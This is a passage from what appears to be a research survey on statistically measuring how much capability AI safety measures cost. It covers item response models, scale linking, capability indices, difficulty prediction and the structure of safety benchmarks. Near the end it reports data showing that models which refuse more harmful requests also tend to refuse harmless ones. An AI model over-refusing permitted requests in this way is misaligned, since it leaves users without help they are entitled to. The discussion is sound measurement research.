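Missing scores do the most harm when strong models take hard tests and weak models take easy ones. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six kinds of attack, with a third of the pairings missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and one strong product faced mostly hard ones. Ranking by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the products' true order, while a two-parameter item response model recovered the order exactly. In another simulation, every system took every test, and both methods ranked them correctly. Kang generated the data with the same kind of model used to analyse them, so real results would be less tidy, but the weakness of the simple average does not depend on that.

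There are also far fewer AI models to test than students. According to Cook and Eignor, the SAT's makers typically used 2,500 to 3,000 people per question to fit the three-parameter model. A large AI study might include a hundred AI models, many of them closely related. Having so few is a good reason to use a simpler statistical model, even when a more complex one would describe the questions better.

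### Converting one scale into another

Suppose two teams have each fitted an item response model to their own data, and three items appear in both. The teams should agree about these anchors except for the arbitrary zero point and unit, so a straight line should convert one team's difficulties into the other's. The mean–sigma method finds the line by matching the mean and standard deviation (sigma) of the anchors' difficulties:

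| Anchor | Difficulty on first scale | Difficulty on second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The slope of the line is the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.98/0.82 = 1.2. The intercept is the value that makes the means match, here 0.7. Abilities convert by the same rule as difficulties:

θ′ = 1.2θ + 0.7.

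If a safety measure lowers an AI model's ability from 1.0 to 0.8 on the first scale, the converted abilities are 1.90 and 1.66, so the capability cost changes from 0.20 to 0.24. The conversion's intercept cancels in the subtraction, so only its slope affects the capability cost.

The AI model's answers have not changed. To keep the predictions the same, the researcher divides each item's discrimination by 1.2. An item with a discrimination of 1 on the first scale now has 0.83, and 0.83 × 0.24 gives the same loss of 0.20 logits as before. Guessing floors are probabilities, so they do not change.

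Cook and Eignor work through a similar example with 20 common items and get a slope of 1.09. They advise that the common items make up at least a fifth of the test and resemble the rest of it in content and difficulty. With only three common items, as here, an error in one item's difficulty can change the slope a great deal.

The one-parameter model fixes the unit at one logit, so the two scales can differ only by a constant, and a capability cost of 0.20 logits is the same on both. But the anchors in the table are a fifth further apart on the second scale. If both teams had used the one-parameter model with many anchors, this pattern would be evidence that the model did not fit at least one set of results. Shifting the scales to match the means would hide this misfit.

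Once the items are on one scale, a researcher can also convert a score on one test into a score on another without reporting θ. The researcher finds the ability that would produce the given score on the first test, then calculates the expected score at that ability on the second. In an example from Cook and Eignor, 50 correct answers on a new version of an exam correspond to 48.7 on a harder old version, and 40 correspond to 37.8. A drop from 50 to 40 on the new version therefore matches a drop of 10.9 on the old one.

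### Fitting all the results together

The teams could also pool their data and fit a single statistical model. For each AI model, the likelihood includes only the items that model attempted. The fit puts all abilities and difficulties on the same scale, so no conversion is needed afterwards.

Scores from different benchmarks can be linked only if the results overlap. Suppose one group of AI models took only benchmark X and another took only benchmark Y. Adding 1 to the second group's abilities and to the difficulty of Y would leave every prediction unchanged, so the data can't be used to tell which group is more able. Software may still rank the groups, but the ranking will come from the starting assumptions. Kang's simulations required every model to have results on at least two items and every item to have results from at least three models, which is a lenient requirement for real data.

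Joint fitting makes it hard to keep a stable record of capability costs. Each new batch of results changes the estimated difficulties, which changes the estimated abilities even of AI models that nobody has retested, so a capability cost published in January could have a different value in June.

### Holding the item values fixed

To avoid this, a researcher can estimate the item parameters once and hold them fixed when scoring a new version of an AI model. The new version then has no influence on those parameters, and its ability is the only unknown. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items at each of the difficulties −1, 0 and 1, estimated earlier by fitting the one-parameter model to the results of other AI models. The original version solves 211 of the 300 items, and the version with the safety measure solves 200. The expected number solved is 211 at an ability of 1.0 and 200 at an ability of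 0.8, so the capability cost is 0.20.

An error in the frozen values matters less if both versions take the same items. If all the difficulties are 0.3 too high, both abilities come out 0.3 too high and the cost is still 0.20. But if the original version took one benchmark and the modified version took another, any error in the link between the benchmarks would change the measured cost by the same amount. An error of 0.1 could turn a cost of 0.20 into 0.10 or 0.30. Researchers should therefore measure each cost on a single benchmark, and use links to compare costs from different benchmarks.

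The method's main weakness is that it relies on the frozen values staying accurate. Moses warns that the difficulty of an exam question can change with its position and the questions around it. A new prompt or tool can likewise change how difficult a question is for an AI model. When a set saturates, testers can add new questions and place them on the scale by giving them alongside old questions whose values stay fixed.

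### Epoch AI's index

Two organisations already publish results on a common scale. Epoch AI's version starts from the average score on each benchmark, because results for individual items are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. This is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item. C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which takes the place of discrimination. Ho and colleagues left out AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since these do little to connect one benchmark to another.

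The scale's zero point and unit come from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, whose difficulty is set to 0 and slope to 1. One unit of capability is therefore one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a capability cost of 0.05 would be about a twentieth of the difference between them.

The formula predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. Part of the remaining variation comes from specialisation, such as the Claude models' strength in programming, which a single capability number can't represent. The checks on the scale need to test whether several numbers would do better.

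Ho and colleagues describe three other limits that bear on capability costs. First, averaging hides which items an AI model no longer answers correctly. A benchmark's slope also combines how sharply its items separate AI models with how widely the items vary in difficulty. Second, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Third, new benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few AI models do well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. Those scores also provide little information about the slope, so a capability cost measured on a new benchmark would be hard to convert into index units.

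Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same formula in a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Noise can differ between benchmarks and shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. An AI model qualifies for the index if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. The *Overview* also mentions separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which would suit a safety measure that mainly affects one of those areas.

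Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, rather than by using WinoGrande. These two scores determine a linear scale, as the anchors did in the mean–sigma example. They have no margin of error by definition, and the 90% intervals for other AI models describe their positions relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The slopes show why equal losses in percentage points can convert into unequal losses on the index. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4:

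| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 | Expected score at 150 | Index points to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

A fall from 50% to 48% is 0.08 logits on either benchmark. Dividing by each benchmark's slope gives a loss of 1.0 index points on WeirdML and 0.4 on ARC-AGI. If one paper reported this fall on WeirdML and another reported it on ARC-AGI, the capability cost would be more than twice as large in the WeirdML paper.

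Losses of this size are small compared with the published intervals. Epoch AI places OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The interval for the difference between two versions of one AI model could be narrower, because both would share the errors in the benchmarks' estimated difficulties. However, the index treats the noise in each score as independent. If an AI model is unusually good at programming, both versions will probably beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark, and the index would treat these as two unrelated errors. An interval calculated from the standard model could therefore be too wide for a before-and-after comparison.

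### CAISI's scale

CAISI, the US government body that tested GLM-5.2, works from individual items and uses the one-parameter model. CAISI chose this model because it is simple and predicts results well. It estimates each AI model's ability in logits, then converts the estimate into points similar to chess Elo ratings. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI defines 400 points as a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. Since ln(10) is 2.30, one logit is 400/2.30, or about 174 points, and a capability cost of 0.20 logits is about 35 points.

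CAISI (2026) used this scale to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a fit that covered 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. The model scored 800 points, with a 95% margin of error of ±28. If a version with a new safety measure had the same margin and the two errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be 28 × √2, or about ±40 points. A 35-point drop in capability would then be indistinguishable from zero.

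The errors would probably not be independent if both versions took the same tasks. A task whose estimated difficulty is too high raises both abilities, and a task that happens to suit the original version will often suit the modified one too. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the margin becomes

28 × √(2(1 − r)).

If the correlation between two versions' results is 0.8, for example, the margin for the pair is about 18 points, and a loss of 35 points would clearly exceed it. CAISI publishes margins for separate AI models but not this correlation, so nobody can calculate the margin for a pair of versions without the task-by-task results.

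CAISI also used its item model to estimate missing results. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 hard cybersecurity challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI estimated its score on the full set as 32%. This is reasonable if the AI model would do about as well on the missing tasks as their known difficulties and its other results suggest. However, the estimated results add no new evidence about ability, and they could not show whether a safety measure would have made the AI model refuse some of the missing tasks.

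### What can shift the scale

Anchors can leak into training data. In the mean–sigma example, suppose the AI models used to set the second scale had seen the hardest anchor in training, so that its difficulty came out as 1.3 instead of 1.9. The slope would fall from 1.2 to 0.92, and the cost of 0.20 would convert to 0.18 instead of 0.24. If all three anchors had leaked and each looked 0.6 easier, the slope and the converted cost would stay at 1.2 and 0.24, but every converted ability would be 0.6 too low. Uneven leaks therefore distort capability costs more than even leaks do, and even leaks mainly distort comparisons between AI models.

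Results reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different tests. Batzner and colleagues cite two MMLU scores for the same AI model, LLaMA 65B, of 63.7% and 48.8%. The difference came from the software that ran the benchmark and amounts to 0.61 logits, three times the capability cost in the example. When Batzner and colleagues reran a set of published tests, they found that one benchmark's questions differed despite the same recipe being used. On another, some AI models had received zeros in the published results because their recorded answers were empty. Anyone using those results as anchors would have mistaken faults in the records for differences in ability or difficulty.

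A change of scaffold is harder to correct for than a change in difficulty because its effect depends on the AI model, as in Bulut's data on coding agents. Batzner and colleagues report that, on a test of reproducing scientific results, replacing one scaffold with another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another, so no single constant could correct for the change. CAISI controls scaffolds and token budgets across its benchmarks. Epoch AI does so for its own tests but also uses outside results, where the set-up often varies.

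The size of a unit can also change when the scores of the models that define it are re-estimated. One point on Epoch AI's index is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new benchmarks widened that gap by 10% on the underlying scale and changed nothing else, a published capability loss of 2.0 points would become 1.8.

Finally, the overall figure depends on how much weight each subject has. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, but this does not give them equal influence, because tasks that an AI model almost always solves carry little information about its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks. A rough calculation from its average scores, treating the tasks within each benchmark as equally hard, gives these shares of influence on its overall ability:

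| Domain | Nominal weight | Approximate influence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 20% | 29% |
| Software engineering | 20% | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 25% |
| Natural sciences | 20% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 4% |

A safety measure that lowered the log-odds by 0.5 on every mathematics task and did not affect other domains would reduce the overall score by about 4 points. The same drop on abstract reasoning tasks alone would reduce it by about 25 points. Much of the research on the safety tax uses mathematics benchmarks, so an overall index of this kind could miss the losses those papers report. Researchers should publish the capability loss in each domain as well as the total.

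### The dispute over CAISI's benchmarks

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of the results behind CAISI's conclusion:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
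| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall points | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but finished 199 points behind it, meaning its odds of solving a given task were about a third as high. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argued that the first three benchmarks in the table explain the large gap in points and may exaggerate the difference in capability. It noted that CAISI had extrapolated the cybersecurity score from a subset, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. The newsletter found a gap of roughly three to seven months between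 open and closed models on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 index points, but this figure is for the leading open models in general, not V4 Pro alone.

CAISI committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results, which guards against cherry-picking, and the questions in private benchmarks are less likely to have leaked. The suite may still not give a fair picture of general capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro may do well on public tests because its developers trained it towards them, or because it is better at science and mathematics than at programming and abstract puzzles. CAISI's results fit both explanations. Private benchmarks in science and mathematics would help to distinguish them, because a model that owed its public scores to leaked questions should fall behind on those too.

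CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, published two months later, used a changed suite of 15 benchmarks and reported results in four domains. These did not include abstract reasoning, which had the most influence on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by the rough calculation above. Comparing an AI model's score from the May evaluation with its safety-trained successor's score from the July one would therefore mix the effect of the safety measure with the effect of the new suite. Both versions need to be in the same fit, or in two fits that share the same frozen item values.

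## Predicting difficulty when test results are too few or too high

Frozen item values can link two benchmarks only if those values are well estimated. An item's difficulty is estimated from the record of which AI models solved it, and sometimes that record isn't enough to determine a value.

A new item has no test results, and results from a handful of models give only an imprecise estimate of its difficulty. If 12 models each attempt an item once, with a 50% chance of solving it, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.58 logits, nearly three times a capability cost of 0.2 logits. More attempts per model reduce this noise, but they don't show whether the item would be equally hard for a model that wasn't tested.

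When every model solves an item, its difficulty has no finite estimate, and the results set only an upper limit. Suppose one model solves an item in five attempts out of five. A model with a 55% chance of success on each attempt would do this about one time in 20, so the item's difficulty could be 0.2 logits below the model's ability or ten logits below it. Software that uses a prior will still report a finite value, but that value comes mostly from the prior. Items that no model solves have the same problem, except that the results set only a lower limit.

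Tasks that agents always or never solve are common. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 programming tasks that one coding agent had attempted about five times each. The agent solved 49.8% of them every time, 32.5% never, and 17.7% some of the time. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, fitted the one-parameter model to 11 agents' results on 250 tasks. It places 66 tasks (interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability. Its chart marks the tasks that every agent always or never solved, so that readers can discount their positions.

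In the one-parameter model, a before-and-after comparison on identical items does not require knowing the items' difficulties, but researchers need them to compare losses from different benchmarks and to pick informative items.

### Human completion time

One substitute is the time a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of t, the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it:

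log-odds of success = β(log h − log t).

For each AI agent, METR fits h, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success, and β, which describes how sharply success falls with length. OpenAI's o1 had an h of about 39 minutes. Because the task length t comes from people, adding new agents to the data doesn't change it, whereas adding them to a joint item response fit would shift the difficulties. *BRIDGE* (2026) connects the two approaches by fitting a straight line between item response difficulty and log human time. It uses the line to predict human times, but a researcher could also use a new task's human time to place it on the ability scale.

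Tasks that take humans the same time can still differ a lot in difficulty for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore adds two random amounts to the difficulty that human time predicts, one for the task and one for its family of similar tasks. If human time determined difficulty exactly, an AI model's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share is higher, as one would expect if some one-hour tasks are easy for AI models and others are nearly impossible.

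People and AI models find different things hard for several reasons. A model can recall in seconds a fact that a person would have to look up, and it may have seen a similar problem in training. These make a task easier for the model, while length can make simple work harder. Ten easy additions marked all-or-nothing take no more mathematical skill than one, but they give the model more chances to slip. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that models may solve very hard college mathematics and still fail at basic arithmetic. A forum post by one of their co-authors, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, gives the example of models that handle advanced mathematics but play Pokémon badly.

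This divergence can make a capability cost look too small. Suppose 100 tasks each take people an hour, and an AI model solves half of them. Half the tasks are 3 logits below the model's ability and half are 3 logits above. A safety measure then lowers its ability by 0.5 logits. The score falls only from 50.0% to 47.7%, because none of the tasks was close to the model's level. A researcher who treated the tasks as equally difficult would estimate a loss of 0.09 logits, less than a fifth of the true loss.

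METR's formula partly guards against this error. When a test covers tasks of many lengths, hidden variation in difficulty makes success fall more gradually as tasks get longer, so the fitted β is smaller and the same drop in score converts into a larger loss. But no fit can measure a loss on tasks that the test leaves out. If safety training caused a model to make careless mistakes in long routine work, which people find easy, a test made up of tasks that people find hard could miss the loss.

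### Predicting difficulty from an item's content

Exam companies usually find the difficulty of new questions by including them, unscored, in live exams. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes predicting difficulty from their text instead, and warns that methods built on hand-picked features may transfer poorly to other subjects.

Zhou and colleagues rated what each item demands of whoever attempts it. They wrote 18 rubrics, covering demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and volume of work. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example items per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

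A model's ability on one rubric is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. For natural science, Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3 and its accuracy on the relevant items was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that copying the level-5 items 500 times would lower the accuracy to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. A researcher could measure abilities this way before and after a safety measure to see which fell. The levels come from written descriptions, however, so a step from 3 to 4 need not equal a step from 4 to 5.

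To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 AI models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They report the AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average AUC was 0.84 on held-out items, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the items' text did equally well on held-out items, but worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings' advantage is therefore largest on unfamiliar material, where a researcher without test results needs them. The ratings transferred least well for reasoning models, for which the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of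 very hard items.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict item response difficulty itself. They fit the one-parameter model to coding agents' results, freeze the difficulties, and fit a regression that predicts them from features of each task. A language model extracts the features from the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. These are the AUCs, with GSO being a test of making software run faster:

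| What was new | Average success rates only | With task features | Model that saw the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All of GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Much of the 0.84 comes from knowing which agents are strong, since a prediction that ignores the task reaches 0.72. This 0.84 is therefore a weaker result than Zhou and colleagues' 0.84, which comes from predicting each AI model's results separately. Ge and colleagues describe the predictions for new benchmarks as "a coarse first estimate".

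Al-Haque and Johnson used only features that a program can count, such as the number of separate edits in the reference solution and the number of files in the project, so anyone can reproduce them without running a language model. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.863, and scattered edits and large projects were the main signs of a hard task. But all the results came from one agent, and it solved most of its tasks either every time or never. A high AUC on such data mainly reflects telling very easy tasks from very hard ones. To measure a small capability cost, a researcher needs to estimate the difficulty of the tasks in between.

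Regression also tends to pull predictions towards the average, so predicted difficulties are closer together than the real ones. A researcher who relies on the predictions will tend to underestimate the loss of ability, as in the example of the one-hour tasks.

### Asking a language model which item is harder

A language model can compare two items and pick the harder one instead of rating each item separately. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions from their text have had limited success. It examines whether a language model's judgements of difficulty or its own attempts at the questions are more informative. If a model judges difficulty by what people find hard, its judgements would have the same errors as estimates based on human completion time.

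The Bradley–Terry model turns many comparisons into a scale. As *SynthRL* (2025) writes it for difficulty, the chance of judging item i harder than item j is

P = σ(dᵢ − dⱼ),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two difficulties. The form is the same as in the one-parameter model, but the unit is different. A gap of 1 means that the judge picks the harder item 73% of the time, not that an AI model's log-odds of solving the two items differ by 1. A judge that always ordered two items correctly would put them infinitely far apart, even if one was barely harder than the other. Before using these values to estimate a capability cost, a researcher needs some items with known difficulties to convert the unit.

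### Computing difficulty from an item's structure

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) calculates difficulty from the item itself, whereas all the methods above depend on people, earlier results or a judge's opinion. The items are sequences, such as the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols, and the AI model has to give the next five terms. An item's difficulty reflects how long a systematic search for its rule would take.

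A small language model serves as the reference machine. The procedure looks for the cheapest hint that lets this model continue the sequence correctly:

difficulty = bits in the hint + log₂(tokens generated).

The number of bits in a hint depends on how predictable the hint is to the reference model once it has read the visible terms. A 20-bit hint that leads to an answer after 1,024 tokens gives a difficulty of 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30 bits. Each further bit doubles the length of the search. The procedure also discards ambiguous items, such as "a, b, b, c, c", which could continue with "c" if the nth letter appears n times, or with "d" if every letter after the first appears twice.

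The procedure generated 151 items, 51 of which passed every filter with Qwen3-14B as the reference model. Across 12 AI models, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success. The number of bits in the visible terms alone had a correlation of −0.68, so a good part of the accuracy comes from how complicated the sequence looks. Among the ten models listed in Epoch AI's index, ability in bits had a correlation of 0.76 with the index.

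This method can assign a difficulty to an item that no current AI model can solve, provided the small model can solve it with a hint. The value is only an upper limit, because someone may later find a hint that gives a lower one. It also depends heavily on the reference model. On the curves fitted with Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to two thirds at 129 bits, but with the weaker Qwen3-8B this happens at 194 bits. A capability cost in bits therefore makes sense only if the reference model stays the same. The test also covers only sequences, so it could miss a loss in programming or scientific knowledge.

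### How the spread of difficulty changes the measured loss

Good difficulty values also help explain why the same loss of ability produces different drops in score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale. If s(z) is a model's chance of success at difficulty z, then

change in score = average of [s_after(zᵢ) − s_before(zᵢ)] over the items.

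The change depends on where the items are as well as on what happened to the model. Suppose a safety measure lowers a model's ability from 2.0 to 1.8. In the one-parameter model, four benchmarks would give these results:

| Item difficulties | Before | After | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 |
| Equal numbers at −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0 |
| Half at −2, half at 6 | 50.0% | 49.6% | 0.4 |
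| All at −2 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 0.4 |

The third benchmark is as insensitive as the saturated one in the last row, even though the model starts at 50% on it. A mid-range score does not guarantee that any items are near the model's level.

Sun, Yu and colleagues call a stretch of the scale without items a coverage gap. They prove that a change in performance can escape every statistical test, however often researchers repeat the benchmark, if it is confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap. A general loss of ability is easier to detect. In the one-parameter model, items within about 1.8 logits of the AI model's ability are at least half as sensitive to such a loss as the best-placed items, so only wide gaps hide it.

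A mismatch occurs when the benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the mix a researcher cares about. Suppose a safety measure reduces success by ten points on hard items and leaves easy ones alone. A benchmark with 20% hard items shows a loss of two points, but a user whose work is 60% hard items loses six. Sun, Yu and colleagues measure mismatch by W, the average distance one would have to move the items to match the target mix. The benchmark can misstate the change in score by at most

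L × W,

where L is the fastest rate at which the change varies with difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, MATH-500 has a W of 0.164 from an even spread. If a safety measure's damage rose steadily from nothing on the easiest items to 30 points on the hardest, L would be 0.3. The loss would average 15 points under an even spread, but the MATH-500 score could be out by as much as 4.9 points.

The study estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks, mostly by running 12 AI models of very different sizes up to 32 times on each item. Ten benchmarks had a W of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. AIME24's largest gap covered 18% of the scale, and its five largest together covered half. Having more items does not always prevent large gaps. HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, had one covering 16.5% of the scale.

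Sun, Yu and colleagues recommend an even spread of difficulties as the neutral target when nobody knows which difficulties matter. This target is neutral only on the chosen scale, because rescaling the difficulties could make the spread uneven even if their order stayed the same. They also set 0 at each benchmark's easiest item and 1 at its hardest, so a gap of 0.1 can be more logits on one benchmark than on another.

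To fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, BenchFill has a language model rewrite existing items towards the missing difficulties, then runs AI models of known ability on the new items to check how hard they are. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by an average of 33%. The method works less well for items too hard for the strongest available model, because no model would solve them and their difficulty would again be uncertain.

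### Looking for a loss behind a perfect score

If both versions of a model solve nearly every item, a researcher can still compare how they solved them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of solved items, including reasoning and tool use, reveal ability on harder ones. The study simulated saturation with past results, using models released in one half-year as references and those released in the next as targets. The saturated set contained the items that the three strongest reference models all solved. An item response model fitted to the remaining items gave each target's true ability. The prediction methods used only correct solutions from the saturated set.

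The best method had a language model compare the targets' transcripts pairwise with those of reference models whose abilities were known. Over 16 target models, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target the references' average ability. Two other methods, scoring transcripts one at a time and using features such as length, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and neither was significantly better than the baseline. Of the four subjects, pairwise comparison reduced the error significantly only in coding (from 2.14 to 0.14) and cybersecurity (from 1.39 to 0.26).

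The baseline is easy to beat because newer models are usually better than the previous half-year's average. A forecast that continued the trend would have been harder to beat. An error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.5 on the study's ability scale, which is too large for measuring most capability costs.

Comparing two versions of one model directly might be more sensitive, since they share many of the quirks that mislead a judge. Suppose both versions solve the same 400 items, and a judge that doesn't know which is which prefers the original's solution 60% of the time. If the judgements were independent and the judge had no real preference, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a 10-point departure from 50%. The result would show that the judge noticed a change in the solutions, but not that the model's ability had fallen.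 The study did not test this use.

Judges' predictions need to be treated with caution. They failed most clearly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared and judges working from older reference models underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the squared error but left it large. Safety training such as DirectRefusal can also shorten a model's reasoning, which a judge could mistake for weaker ability. A control model trained on equally short answers to harmless requests would help check for this. If the judge preferred the original model over the safety-trained version by a wider margin than over the control, harder test items would be worth building to measure the loss.

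## Measuring the safety side of the tradeoff

A better scale for the ability a model loses doesn't improve the measurement of the safety gained in return. Suppose one safety measure lowers a model's ability by 0.2 logits and another lowers it by 0.3. Even if both figures are exact, a developer can't choose between the measures without knowing how much safer each one made the model. The usual evidence for that is another set of benchmark scores. Safety benchmarks have ceilings, faulty marking and uneven difficulty, as capability benchmarks do, and it is often less clear what they measure.

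### How many things safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected results from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. An item here is a prompt, and a model "solves" it by responding in the way the benchmark counts as safe, for example by refusing to write malware. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight abilities. Then, using the 134 AI models with complete results, they looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the correlations among the eight. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

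- Refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, lie at one end of this factor. OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are between −0.67 and −0.77, so the AI models that refuse the most harmful requests also tend to refuse the most harmless ones.
- Truthfulness. This factor comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).
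- Contextual harm. This factor comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The third factor is the least certain, and some statistical criteria favour only two. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that rely on string matching, in which a program searches each answer for set phrases, so their correlation could come partly from the scoring method. The evidence for more than one factor is much stronger, since every criterion rejected a single factor.

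An average over safety benchmarks can hide the effect of a safety measure or even reverse it. Suppose a measure raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 80% to 95%, but lowers the share of harmless requests it answers from 90% to 75%. With one benchmark of each kind, the average safety score stays at 85%. With three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, it rises from 82.5% to 90%, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score involves a choice about how to value the different outcomes, and recommend reporting the abilities separately.

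Even one benchmark can mix several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of its four relevant datasets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. They therefore analysed the fourth, HarmBench, using results from 81 AI models on 398 usable items. They fitted several item response models to part of the results and tested how well each predicted the rest. One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted better than any with a single ability. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions when they removed the copyright items, but by less.

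Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them, which has little to do with whether it would help someone build a weapon. A safety measure that only stopped a model reproducing protected text could therefore raise its score by up to 25 points. The mix of request types also affects comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability differed on 13 items, but on only one when matched separately for each type of request. They caution that the finer matching may have hidden some real differences between the developers.

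### Safety scores that track ability

Some safety benchmarks may mostly measure capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If benchmarks labelled "bias" all measure bias, their rankings of models should correlate more strongly with each other than with rankings on reasoning benchmarks. But rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with rankings on other benchmarks of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse.

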